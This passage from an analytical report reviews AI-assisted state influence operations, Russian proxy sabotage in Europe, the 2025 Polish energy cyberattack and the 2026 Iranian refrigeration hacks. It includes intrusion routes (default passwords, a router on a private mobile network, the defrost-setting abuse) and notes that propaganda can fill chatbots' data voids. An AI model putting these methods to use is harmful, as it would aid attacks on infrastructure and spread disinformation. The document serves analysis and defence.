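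Anthropic placed the campaign in category three on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads, from one community on one platform (category one) to the widest public impact (category six). Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files had reached their intended audiences, although in its summary of trends it mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The scale is also poorly suited to this kind of campaign because it is built around public attention, and a false witness who convinces a dozen diplomats may matter more than a post with a million views.

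### A front research center and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at news outlets in several countries. The Russians ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Using the false name Mia Clark, they hired and paid local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

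The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write scripts for audio recordings and make fake leaked documents. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The hoax that spread furthest began in May 2026, when the Russians, by their own account, posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR found a Peruvian news report of one such event (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European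 Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation category five, the highest rating it had given any campaign it had disrupted.

There is not enough evidence to credit AI with this success. OpenAI knows about the hoax from reports the Russian operators wrote with ChatGPT, and in most cases it did not see them use its models to create the campaign material. The operators may have used other AI tools, but a person could have written an email to a school in a few minutes. In the reports, they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against news coverage.

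The Iranian campaign used AI more directly. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). At least 21 appeared in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. Others appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post without review.

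One hundred articles over 16 months is about six a month, less than one for each invented journalist. A few human writers could have produced that many, so the gain from AI was probably better English. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years earlier. A state with good English writers didn't need AI for this. In 2016 and 2017, Russian military intelligence placed articles in American outlets under the invented name Alice Donovan.

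Using ChatGPT also made both campaigns easier to detect. Linvill said the Russians' attempt to save work "helped get them caught". OpenAI still could not say for certain who was behind either campaign. It found possible links between the Russians and Politology, a group that grew out of the influence network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary company. The Iranian activity looked like the work of a company for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the company or its client.

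### From output to political effect

The evidence thins at each step from output to effect.

| Campaign | Output | Reach | Belief | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly | 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI | Tens of thousands of users repeated one invented story | Changed survey answers, with or without AI | Members of Congress repeated the story, but its effect on policy is unknown |
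| GTG-24015 | Unknown share of state media's output | One post with about 2,000 views, and some television | Not measured | Unknown |
| GTG-84002 | Briefings, testimony, files on critics and about 300 fake accounts | Category three | Not measured | None confirmed |
| Russian front center | More than 60 articles, plus fake leaks and hoaxes | Category five | Not measured | A school event and one politician's suggestion |
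| Iranian journalists | Almost 100 articles, plus comments | Category four for articles, two for comments | Not measured | None known |

How much a campaign publishes is a poor guide to how many people it reaches. Anthropic also found a French advertising agency that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Most of those it identified drew little response, and it rated the operation category two. The Iranians published only about 100 articles but reached category four, because they used outlets that already had readers, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

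OpenAI found that, among the 30 covert campaigns it exposed over two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake social media accounts (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told NPR in 2024 that AI raises volume and improves translation but does not solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Anthropic found that material reached the widest real audience when state media distributed it, including by radio and television.

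In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that had limited reach despite its elaborate front. It was built around the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Brandt notes in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 had come from elsewhere online, according to Bitdefender, a security company.

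The Breakout Scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether people believe it. An official who denounces a forgery or a journalist who debunks it extends its reach, even if their audiences end up better informed. Nobody has surveyed people who came across the 2026 campaigns in ordinary life, so the only evidence of how such material affects opinions comes from the persuasion experiments, whose participants had agreed to read it.

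### Moldova's election as a check

Moldova's 2025 election can help test claims that influence campaigns have political effects, because foreign interference was heavy and the result is known. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reported serious foreign interference, illicit financing, cyberattacks and widespread disinformation. The Moldovan monitoring group Promo-LEX also listed voter bribery and paid protests, according to the news agency Moldpres.

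The governing pro-European party nevertheless won 50.2 percent of the vote and 55 of 101 seats. The main pro-Russian bloc won 24.2 percent and 26 seats, six fewer than before. All this pressure together did not produce a pro-Russian majority, so AI-written articles cannot reliably decide an election.

The propaganda may still have had an effect. The governing party kept its majority but lost eight seats, and nobody knows how it would have done without the interference. A shift of roughly three percentage points to rival parties would have taken away its majority. Other influences may have helped the party. Promo-LEX (2025) criticized the misuse of administrative resources and restrictions on some political actors, and publicity about Russian interference may have brought out pro-European voters.

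In a close vote, even a tiny effect could change the result. In October 2024 Moldovans voted by 749,719 to 739,155 to write the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution. If 5,283 "yes" voters, about one in 280 of those who cast valid votes, had switched sides, the proposal would have failed. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect a change that small. Moldovan police also said that a Russian-backed network had paid more than 130,000 people before the vote. With bribery on that scale, a researcher could hardly isolate the effect of a few thousand articles.

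### Distrust and chatbots' answers

Propaganda might also do harm without persuading anyone of a particular story, because people who come to think that anything could be fake may stop believing true reports. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found some support for this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in the American Political Science Review in 2025. Politicians who dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing when the report was written, but not when it was on video.

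Distrust can also send people to better sources. In a 2025 experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues, readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung tried to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The task lowered their trust in news, including news from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, but they visited the paper's website slightly more often afterward and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. These readers already subscribed to a respected newspaper, and people without a source they trust might read less news instead.

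Neither experiment measured what a foreign campaign adds to distrust that already exists. Turnout in Moldova rose by almost four percentage points in 2025. BROD's *Parliamentary Election Observation Mission in Moldova 2025* reported that voting went well at polling stations but that this technical success hid a deeper challenge to the election's fairness.

False material could also reach people through AI assistants, which search the web and learn from text published there. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated Russian disinformation, while 8 percent referred to Pravda sites.

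The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network had promoted, and it designed some of its prompts to draw out false answers. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the problem came mostly from "data voids", topics with little reliable material. An article in Lawfare also argues that the trouble arises where credible coverage is sparse, and reports that a chatbot correctly identified a well-documented Russian atrocity. One of the article's main examples is a story, which DC Weekly helped spread, that Ukrainian officials embezzle Western aid to buy yachts and villas.

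The volume of propaganda may therefore matter more for chatbots than for human readers. A fake site that nobody visits has no direct influence, but 50 rewritten versions of its story could fill a data void, and a chatbot could treat them as independent confirmation. Someone would still have to ask the chatbot about the subject, and AI companies can exclude known propaganda sites from their chatbots' searches. Both tests used chatbots from early 2025, so the error rates they found may not apply to current models.

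### When influence becomes coercion

After reports of AI-run Chinese propaganda, the former US defense official Brett Goldstein called it "a whole new level of gray zone conflict", according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Covert propaganda belongs in the gray zone, but it is coercion in Schelling's sense only if it comes with a threat and a demand. None of the campaigns disclosed in 2026 is known to have included both.

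The hoax in Peru damaged Ukraine's reputation but was not tied to any demand on Ukraine. The Iranian articles were meant to change foreign readers' views of a war. The false claims about Sandu were meant to weaken a government that Russia opposed, rather than to press it to change its policy. In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese-origin campaigns that criticized American data centers and tariffs. These were also meant to influence debate, and OpenAI saw no sign that they had shifted public opinion.

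The UAE-linked operation came closer to coercion, because files on lawmakers and UN experts could be used for blackmail. Threatening to publish damaging claims unless an expert dropped an investigation would have been coercion of an individual, but Anthropic reports no such threat. Hackers who steal a government's documents could make a similar threat to a state, and AI would help them search the documents for something embarrassing.

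Propaganda can also make other kinds of pressure more effective. In January 2025 the Russian state company Gazprom stopped supplying gas to Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Such a cutoff does harm by itself, but it puts more pressure on the national government if people blame their own leaders for the cold. False claims of responsibility for an attack could similarly add to public fear. In these cases the threat comes from the cutoff or the attack, and AI-written articles only make it politically harder to resist.

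In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to interfere in choices that another state has a right to make freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. Some lawyers argue that covertly manipulating an election is coercion even without a threat, because it takes the decision away from voters. Others reply that voters who read propaganda can still choose for themselves. Buying votes or changing the count would be a clearer violation than publishing false articles, whether or not AI wrote them.

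## Sabotage in Europe through hired proxies

European governments accuse Russia of having attacked them with arson, explosives, drones and hacking since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The campaign is the leading current case of sustained coercion below the threshold of war. The propaganda campaigns of 2026 had no known demand, but this one's is easy to guess, because Moscow objects to Western arms for Ukraine and many of the targets make or transport those arms. Hired outsiders carry out most of the attacks, and there is hardly any public evidence that they use AI. The campaign therefore gives a good idea of what a state can already do cheaply without AI.

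### Counting the attacks

The risk-intelligence firm Dragonfly counted more than 800 incidents potentially linked to Russia between the invasion of Ukraine and August 2026, according to the Newsweek report *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). Dragonfly recorded 194 in the first eight months of 2026, up 62 percent on a year earlier, compared with 177 in all of 2024 and 59 in 2023.

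Stray military drones from the war in Ukraine account for over a third of the incidents. A drone that comes down in Romania by accident is dangerous but not coercive. Without the stray drones, the 2026 figure would be at most about 129. Dragonfly's growth rate implies about 120 incidents in total in the same months of 2025. The other incidents grew by only about 8 percent if none of those in 2025 involved a stray drone, or by the full 62 percent if stray drones made up the same share in both years.

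The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London studied unexplained drone flights in a dozen NATO countries and Ireland between August 2024 and February 2026. Some closed major airports, and others reached bases that host nuclear weapons. The institute judged it "highly likely" that the Kremlin ran a drone campaign over Europe. Excluding all drone incidents from a count of attacks would miss such flights, but including them all would count accidents as attacks.

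Other attacks are missing from the count because they look like accidents or because police cannot connect them to a sponsor. Arrest figures show that police work is uneven. The Baltic states made 89 arrests for 100 incidents, while Germany, France and the United Kingdom together made 69 for 210. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and made no arrests.

Dragonfly also found that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. It believes Moscow was forced to outsource because European governments had expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, since trained officers probably leave fewer traces than amateurs.

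A separate dataset kept by IISS shows less dramatic results. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that IISS found a 16 percent rise in sabotage in the 12 months through September 2026, while Russia's overall intelligence activity in Europe declined. The reported percentages imply about 90 recorded incidents of all kinds in that year, or seven or eight a month, compared with the roughly 24 a month that Dragonfly counted.

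| Who counted | 2023 to 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | Tripled, from 59 to 177 | About 120 in the first eight months | 194 in the first eight months |
| IISS | Almost quadrupled | Fell in the first part of the year | Up 16 percent in the year to September |
| CSIS | Nearly tripled | Four in the first half | No figure |
| German police, Germany only | No figure | No figure | More than 165 by early September |

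bne IntelliNews's *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026) gives the IISS figures for 2024, and *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* gives those of its publisher, CSIS, a Washington research institute. The three counts agree well about the jump in 2024 but disagree about 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that Seth Jones of CSIS found only four cases of sabotage or attempted sabotage in six months of that year. The German number comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Germany records 165+ suspected sabotage acts and 1k drone flights in 2026* (2026). German police logged almost as many suspected acts as Dragonfly did in all of Europe, presumably because police record a suspicion before they know whether a foreign state was involved.

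The change in methods worries IISS more than the total. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14 in a year, and incidents with explosives from four to 11. These numbers are small, and an increase in arson at least this large would happen about one time in 11 even if the underlying rate had not changed. The combined increase from 11 to 25 would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time, but that calculation assumes the attacks are independent, and a single gang may be behind several fires.

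### The drone at Leipzig

On August 4, 2026, a drone loaded with explosives flew into a parked Ukrainian An-124 cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport in eastern Germany. The explosives did not go off, and a bus driver found the drone on the ground hours later. The plane was empty but had recently carried ammunition from France, according to *The GRU's dud drone* (Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026), a joint investigation by The Insider and Der Spiegel. *How luck, not security, prevented disaster at Leipzig airport* (The Irish Times, 2026) credits a defective detonator and the driver's alertness with preventing a disaster. Ten days later, investigators found a third drone in a field beside the airport (*Third drone found near Leipzig airport with traces of explosives*, The Insider, 2026).

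Germany took four weeks to blame Russia publicly. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said on September 1 that investigators recognized the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine (ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026)). He said the device pointed to considerable technical expertise but that "low-level" agents had apparently carried out the plan. He did not say which Russian agency they had worked for. A few days earlier, a US intelligence source had named Russian military intelligence, the GRU, according to ABC News' *Explosive drone at German airport linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026).

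In October, Dobrokhotov and Grozev published names. Their evidence includes a January photograph of a GRU colonel walking in Moscow with an arms dealer who knew about military drones. Phone records show that three weeks before the attack, the dealer called a small-business owner from the Russian city of Pskov. The business owner held Latvian citizenship, so he could enter the European Union freely, which may be more useful to the GRU than any skill in sabotage. The photograph and the call establish that the men knew one another, but not what they discussed.

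Russia denies the accusations. Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, called them empty and said Germany had done nothing comparable over the bombing of the Nord Stream gas pipelines, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). Putin said there was no evidence and linked the charge to Germany's domestic political troubles. In September, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov also rejected the wider accusation of hybrid war. Germany has described its evidence but has not published most of it, so outsiders cannot check whether the Leipzig device matches earlier ones. But technical evidence, a US intelligence source and independent journalists all point to Russia, which makes this a stronger case than most.

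The German government closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, ended the contract for a Russian cultural center in Berlin, tightened entry controls for people from Russia and proposed more sanctions. Russia had lost a drone and may no longer have been able to use a few of its recruits.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

The most serious recent cyberattack in the campaign was not the work of hired amateurs. On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

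The wind and solar farms' remote-access devices required only a password, and much of the equipment behind them still had its factory passwords. The hackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operator, so the controllers restarted endlessly. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity. Even if all 30 had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

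Somebody had been exploring the large heating plant's network and stealing information since the spring. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same hackers carried out the earlier and later intrusions. When hackers released malware to erase data at the plant, the plant's security software blocked it.

A smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, came off worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) reconstructs the route:

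1. The hackers broke into a wind farm and took over a router there that used the mobile phone network.
2. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with energy sites.
3. On that network they found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password.
4. They explored the plant's systems for a week, then stopped its industrial controllers and locked them with a password of their own.

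The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators on site limited the damage, as staff had during the Ukrainian blackouts. They began resetting the controllers and reloading backups while the hackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

Contractors were working at the plant that day, and its managers first assumed an engineer had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others. It then took more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because the hackers had wiped the devices they passed through. Without the other attacks, Poland might still regard this one as a contractor's error.

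Investigators also disagree about the culprit. CERT Polska blames a group called Static Tundra, which analysts connect to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos blame a different group, with moderate confidence. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* identifies that group as Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* still named Sandworm in August.

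Both groups belong to the Russian state, so the Polish government can hold Moscow responsible without resolving the disagreement. It would matter much more if the two leading suspects worked for different countries. The disagreement also shows that competent investigators can reach very different conclusions even when they have the malware to examine.

### Why a state hires amateurs

The IISS divides the people in Russia's operations into three groups. By far the largest is unskilled recruits, many of them criminals or vulnerable people who take paid tasks online. Some do not know what is in the parcel they are carrying. A smaller but growing group can handle more complex methods, such as homemade bombs. The third group, Russian intelligence officers, keeps the most difficult and valuable operations for itself.

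Recruits fail often, but they can still be cheaper than trained officers because a failure costs the intelligence service little. In an invented example, a handler pays a recruit €4,000 and spends €1,000 worth of time finding and instructing them. If one attempt in five succeeds, each success costs €25,000. A trained officer in the same example succeeds four times in five but has a one-in-ten chance of arrest on each mission. If an arrest costs the service €1 million in lost training, exposed contacts and diplomatic trouble, the expected loss is €100,000 per mission, or €125,000 per success.

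A failed attack can also benefit Russia. The police have to investigate it, airports and factories have to pay for more protection, and the target country's intelligence service has less time for other work. Henry Wilkinson, Dragonfly's intelligence chief, told Cole that the volume of activity drains security agencies' resources and raises the chance that an attack gets through.

Using recruits also makes the crime harder to trace to Moscow. A teenager hired through an online advertisement to set a fire cannot tell the police which agency paid for it. Even if investigators trace the payment, that may not be enough to legally attribute the crime to Russia.

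This protection is limited because someone has to supply the recruits with money, instructions and sometimes explosives. At Leipzig, German investigators recognized the parts. Hiring a gang instead of scattered individuals also creates links that police can trace. After an arson attack on a ground station for the Starlink satellite network in Poland, Turkish police detained 85 members of a criminal group, and Lithuanian police connected Starlink fires in three EU countries to the same people, according to The Insider.

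Moscow may also care less about hiding its role than it once did. Julianne Smith, a former US ambassador to NATO, has argued that Russia is increasingly willing to carry out operations that it can hardly deny. Recruits for such operations only have to be easy to replace.

### What AI has contributed so far

*From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, an October 2026 commentary by Ahana Datta Fasel for RUSI, a British defense institute, argues that AI agents could extend this model. In her account, Russia gains from being able to hire different people, choose different targets and watch how NATO responds, without committing itself to any one attack. The gain comes from the accumulated burden on the allies, so no single operation has to succeed.

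At present a person has to plan each new attempt after a failure. Datta Fasel points to the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it. An agent given a goal by a human could test one approach after another in the same way, against many targets at once, without needing to understand the politics. She adds that there is no evidence Russia already uses autonomous agents to run a coordinated campaign of this kind.

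The evidence for smaller contributions is thin too:

- Nobody appears to have documented Russian intelligence using AI to recruit or instruct saboteurs. The Russian front center in Latin America did combine ChatGPT with hired locals, but it produced propaganda.
- For planning, the nearest example concerns terrorists. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October that terrorists had tried to use AI to develop methods of reconnaissance and attack. He discussed Russia's use of criminals and volunteers separately.
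- For drones, Anthropic found people in Russia using Claude Code to develop and test software for an autonomous swarm, including functions for selecting and engaging targets. Nobody has connected that work to sabotage in Europe, and Dobrindt's public account of the Leipzig device mentioned no AI.

In Poland the hackers clearly used simple automation. They damaged devices in order of network address, and when an attack failed at one address, it did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network. An ordinary script behaves this way, whereas a capable AI agent would presumably have looked for a way around the obstacle.

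The hackers' failures in Poland also suggest where AI could help attackers. The hackers could not damage workstations whose passwords differed from the usual one. They failed to reach some motor controls at the smaller heating plant because they tried the wrong port, and security software stopped the malware at the large one. An AI agent might have found the right port in seconds, and GTG-20006's method of rebuilding malware is meant to defeat the kind of defense that protected the large plant. With better tools, the attack could have cut off heat to hundreds of thousands of people in midwinter instead of causing a nuisance, although the operators' ability to restart by hand would have limited the outage.

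Datta Fasel's argument is less persuasive for physical sabotage. Software can try again a minute after it fails, but a person who sets a fire may be in jail the next morning, and a replacement has to travel, buy materials and accept the same risk. In the invented example, AI that took over all the handler's work would cut the cost of a success only from €25,000 to €20,000, because most of the money goes to the recruit. Advice that raised the success rate from 20 to 25 percent would save the same amount.

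The saving would matter more if Russia were short of handlers rather than money, because a chatbot could hold thousands of conversations with unreliable strangers, far more than one officer can. It is unknown whether a shortage of handlers is the main constraint. Dragonfly's count tripled in 2024, before capable AI agents existed, so Moscow evidently found enough handlers for that increase.

### NATO and the problem of many small acts

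In August and September 2026, IISS recorded 25 incidents. Its percentages work out to about six in Poland, five in Germany, five in the three Baltic states together and nine elsewhere. No country's incidents in those two months were enough on their own to justify a military response. NATO's 2021 statement lets the allies add cyberattacks together, but they have never said how to count a warehouse fire, a hacked turbine and a stray drone in the same total. Wilkinson told Cole that Russia probably does not know how far it can go either.

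The allies also disagree about whether the attacks are leading to a war or are already part of one. One view published in Ethik und Militär, a journal of military ethics, is that Russia may already be waging war on Europe, so the only real uncertainty is where undeniable military confrontation begins. PRIF Blog's *Not Yet War, but Peace Long Gone* (2026) finds it inadequate to read the attacks either as the opening of a larger confrontation or as the confrontation itself, and concludes that Europe cannot wait until it knows.

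*War Without End* (Greene, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues for firmer responses. It says Europe has "almost never met" the attacks with decisive retaliation, and has failed to deter them less because of ignorance than because the West's responses don't match the way Russia fights. According to the study, Russia's system is inherently biased toward escalation, so the main danger is a much larger attack that nobody intended, which would make waiting the riskier policy. RUSI's *Russia is Losing* adds that Russia's conventional forces are wearing out, which leaves hybrid attacks as the only way of harming Europe that it can sustain.

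There is also a reasonable case for restraint, partly because Russia's results have been poor. IISS found that sabotage had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine or led any European government to abandon Kyiv. European defense spending grew by about 12 percent in 2024 and again in 2025. A government whose opponent is failing has less reason to take risks. Harsh retaliation could also give Moscow a reason to use capabilities it may have held back. Recorded Future's *Preparing for Russia's New Generation Warfare in Europe* judges that the campaign up to January 2026 was probably opportunistic and fell short of Russia's full capabilities. It considers a Russian military operation on NATO territory very unlikely.

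The evidence from past countermeasures is inconclusive. Sabotage fell in early 2025, after governments had expelled Russian officers and stepped up police work. According to Small Wars Journal, these efforts probably contributed to the drop, though this is hard to prove. Attacks later increased again, and the expulsions seem to have pushed Russia toward the recruits who now carry out most of them.

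Much of the disagreement shrinks once a "firmer" response no longer means a military one. Germany closed a consulate, and Estonia decided in November 2026 to close all its border crossings with Russia over a suspected GRU plot against a drone maker. Both responses were firm, and neither brought war visibly closer. The model by Baliga and colleagues suggests saving the harshest measures for cases with strong evidence, which include Leipzig but not most stray drones. The weakness of this approach is that Russia can tolerate losing consulates and border crossings. IISS found that Europe had not yet made sabotage less attractive to the Kremlin.

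The allies may also have less control over the decision than either side of the debate assumes. *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (The News International, 2026) says that IISS has warned of a possible mass-casualty attack. If the detonator at Leipzig had worked while the plane was full of ammunition, NATO might have faced dozens of deaths and a demand to invoke Article 5. As it was, Russia lost a consulate over the same decision to attack.

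## The 2026 refrigeration attacks and the problem of attribution

When refrigerators in shops across Europe began to overheat in the autumn of 2026, Russia was the obvious suspect because European governments already blamed it for arson, explosive drones and the hacking of power plants. Four weeks after the first attack, France named Iran instead. The hackers' method was so simple that it left investigators few clues, and nobody has shown that AI was involved.

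### Two waves of attacks

On the night of October 11, hackers got into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites and set the defrost function to very high temperatures. This function regularly warms a commercial refrigerator for a short time to melt the ice inside it. At a supermarket near Bordeaux, the defrost cycle lasted eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026).

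At least 15 sites caught fire, according to the French government's report on the attack, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). The victims included six large retail groups, several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The hackers also targeted controllers at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. One supermarket owner put the national cost at tens of millions of euros, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026).

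The second wave hit more than 100 businesses in at least 11 countries, from Portugal to Estonia, on the night of November 1. British authorities confirmed attempts against meat processors. A Belgian butcher whose shop had warmed to 18°C estimated losing about $17,000 worth of meat. Hackers also interfered with cold storage at three sites of France's national blood service. Separate monitoring caught the problem in time, and staff moved some of the blood to other units.

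### From Russia to Iran

In a video on November 4, two pro-Russian hacking groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks. Both had a history of attacking exposed industrial equipment, so the claim was plausible. But DomainTools Investigations points out that every detail in the video was already public. Kitson (2026) reports in *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets* that the claims soon disappeared from the internet. The Kremlin called the idea of Russian involvement ridiculous.

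Specialists disagreed as well. Xavier Bellekens of the security company Lupovis thought the evidence pointed to hackers backed by the Russian state. Another company, Sekoia, noted that groups linked to Iran had attacked supermarkets before, in Israel and the United States. In *Supermarket Attacks*, a commentary for CEPA, Cattler (2026) called Russia "a reasonable line of inquiry, but not a conclusion".

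By late October, Microsoft had privately tied that month's attack to Iran, according to people who spoke to Reuters. On November 9 Reuters reported that investigators suspected Iran, and minutes later the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, publicly blamed the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The French report names a unit of the Guards called Shahid Kaveh, which claims attacks through invented activist groups such as CyberAv3ngers. American agencies had already connected the unit to attacks on US water utilities in 2023 (Martin, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, 2026). *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (Irish Times, 2026) also connects it to a wave of attacks on American industrial devices in 2024.

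Iran rejected France's accusations as "baseless and one-sided" (The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (2026)). Its foreign ministry said France wanted to distract the public from French policies toward Iran and the region (Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026)). Denials from Iran and Russia are little evidence for or against their involvement, because both countries routinely deny such operations.

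Romania's national cybersecurity director called the attacks technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. This need not contradict the French finding, because France's report covers only the October wave. Romanian businesses reported attacks in November, after three weeks of news coverage that anyone could have learned from. Iran may have carried out the first wave and imitators the second. Russia was probably the wrong suspect for the October attacks, but no government has published evidence about who was responsible for those in November.

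### The evidence France published

French investigators describe their case as a bundle of clues. None of the four they published would be convincing alone.

| Clue | What the French report says | Why it is weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The same infrastructure also scanned energy and water equipment, using a method Shahid Kaveh has used since at least April | The method relies on a standard industrial protocol |
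| Tool | The hackers used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, as the unit usually does | Anyone can use FOFA |
| Publicity | The unit's propaganda outlet reported the attack on October 13 | The attack was public by then |
| Language | The attack infrastructure contained traces of Farsi | A forger could plant them |

Weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose Shahid Kaveh is one of five equally likely culprits, so the probability that it is guilty starts at 20 percent. Four independent clues, each three times as likely to appear if the unit is guilty as if it is innocent, would raise that probability to 95 percent. But if one forger could have planted all four together, they count as no more than a single clue, and the probability rises only to 43 percent.

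The unit's record is also evidence against it. According to CERT-FR, Shahid Kaveh claimed responsibility for a campaign in March and April 2026 that included attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment. In August, refrigerators failed at six or more shops on American military bases. The Pentagon considers Iran a suspect in those failures too, although the investigation is still open. Someone trying to frame Iran could have chosen refrigerators because of this record, but would also have had to scan the right industrial equipment from the same infrastructure.

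It is unclear how much more the French authorities know. *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, also cited internet addresses traced to Iran. The government's report mentions Iranian addresses only in connection with an older case, so Beccuau may have been relying on unpublished evidence.

That older case is better documented. In July 2024 hackers broke into a French company that runs video displays and tried to show images attacking the participation of Israeli athletes in the Paris Olympics, but the company discovered the intrusion before any were displayed. Investigators found connections from two addresses belonging to Iranian internet providers. They also found that the images had first appeared on a Persian-language Instagram account the day before the company discovered the break-in. This links the hackers to Iranian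 circles much more closely than a news item about an attack that was already publicly known.

DomainTools Investigations rightly says that neither the French attribution nor the Russian groups' claim is supported by independently verified evidence, but the French attribution is more credible. Five French military, intelligence and security agencies support it, and Microsoft reached the same conclusion, while the Russian groups offered only a video of facts from the news.

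### What the attackers needed

The hackers apparently needed little skill. The controllers were reachable from the internet, and many still had their default settings and passwords. The company behind many of the damaged units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Once inside, the hackers could give the same commands as a maintenance technician. DomainTools Investigations rates the method "trivial" and thinks anyone who found the controllers could have used it. Saher Naumaan of the security company Proofpoint told Reuters that the attack was less a measure of Iran's skill than of "how exposed these systems are".

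The work was also easy to automate without AI. Shahid Kaveh has had scripts for finding and controlling several brands of industrial equipment since at least June 2024. If a script took 30 seconds per site, one computer could change the settings at 700 sites in just under six hours. The hackers also had time to prepare, since someone was probing European refrigeration systems weeks before the attacks (Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026)).

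An AI model might have written such a script, and investigators would not necessarily be able to tell. But AI would have been almost no help to a unit that already had the scripts. Targets this poorly protected were already easy to attack, so anyone who expects AI to make this kind of sabotage much more common has to explain what, other than difficulty, had been stopping states from doing it before.

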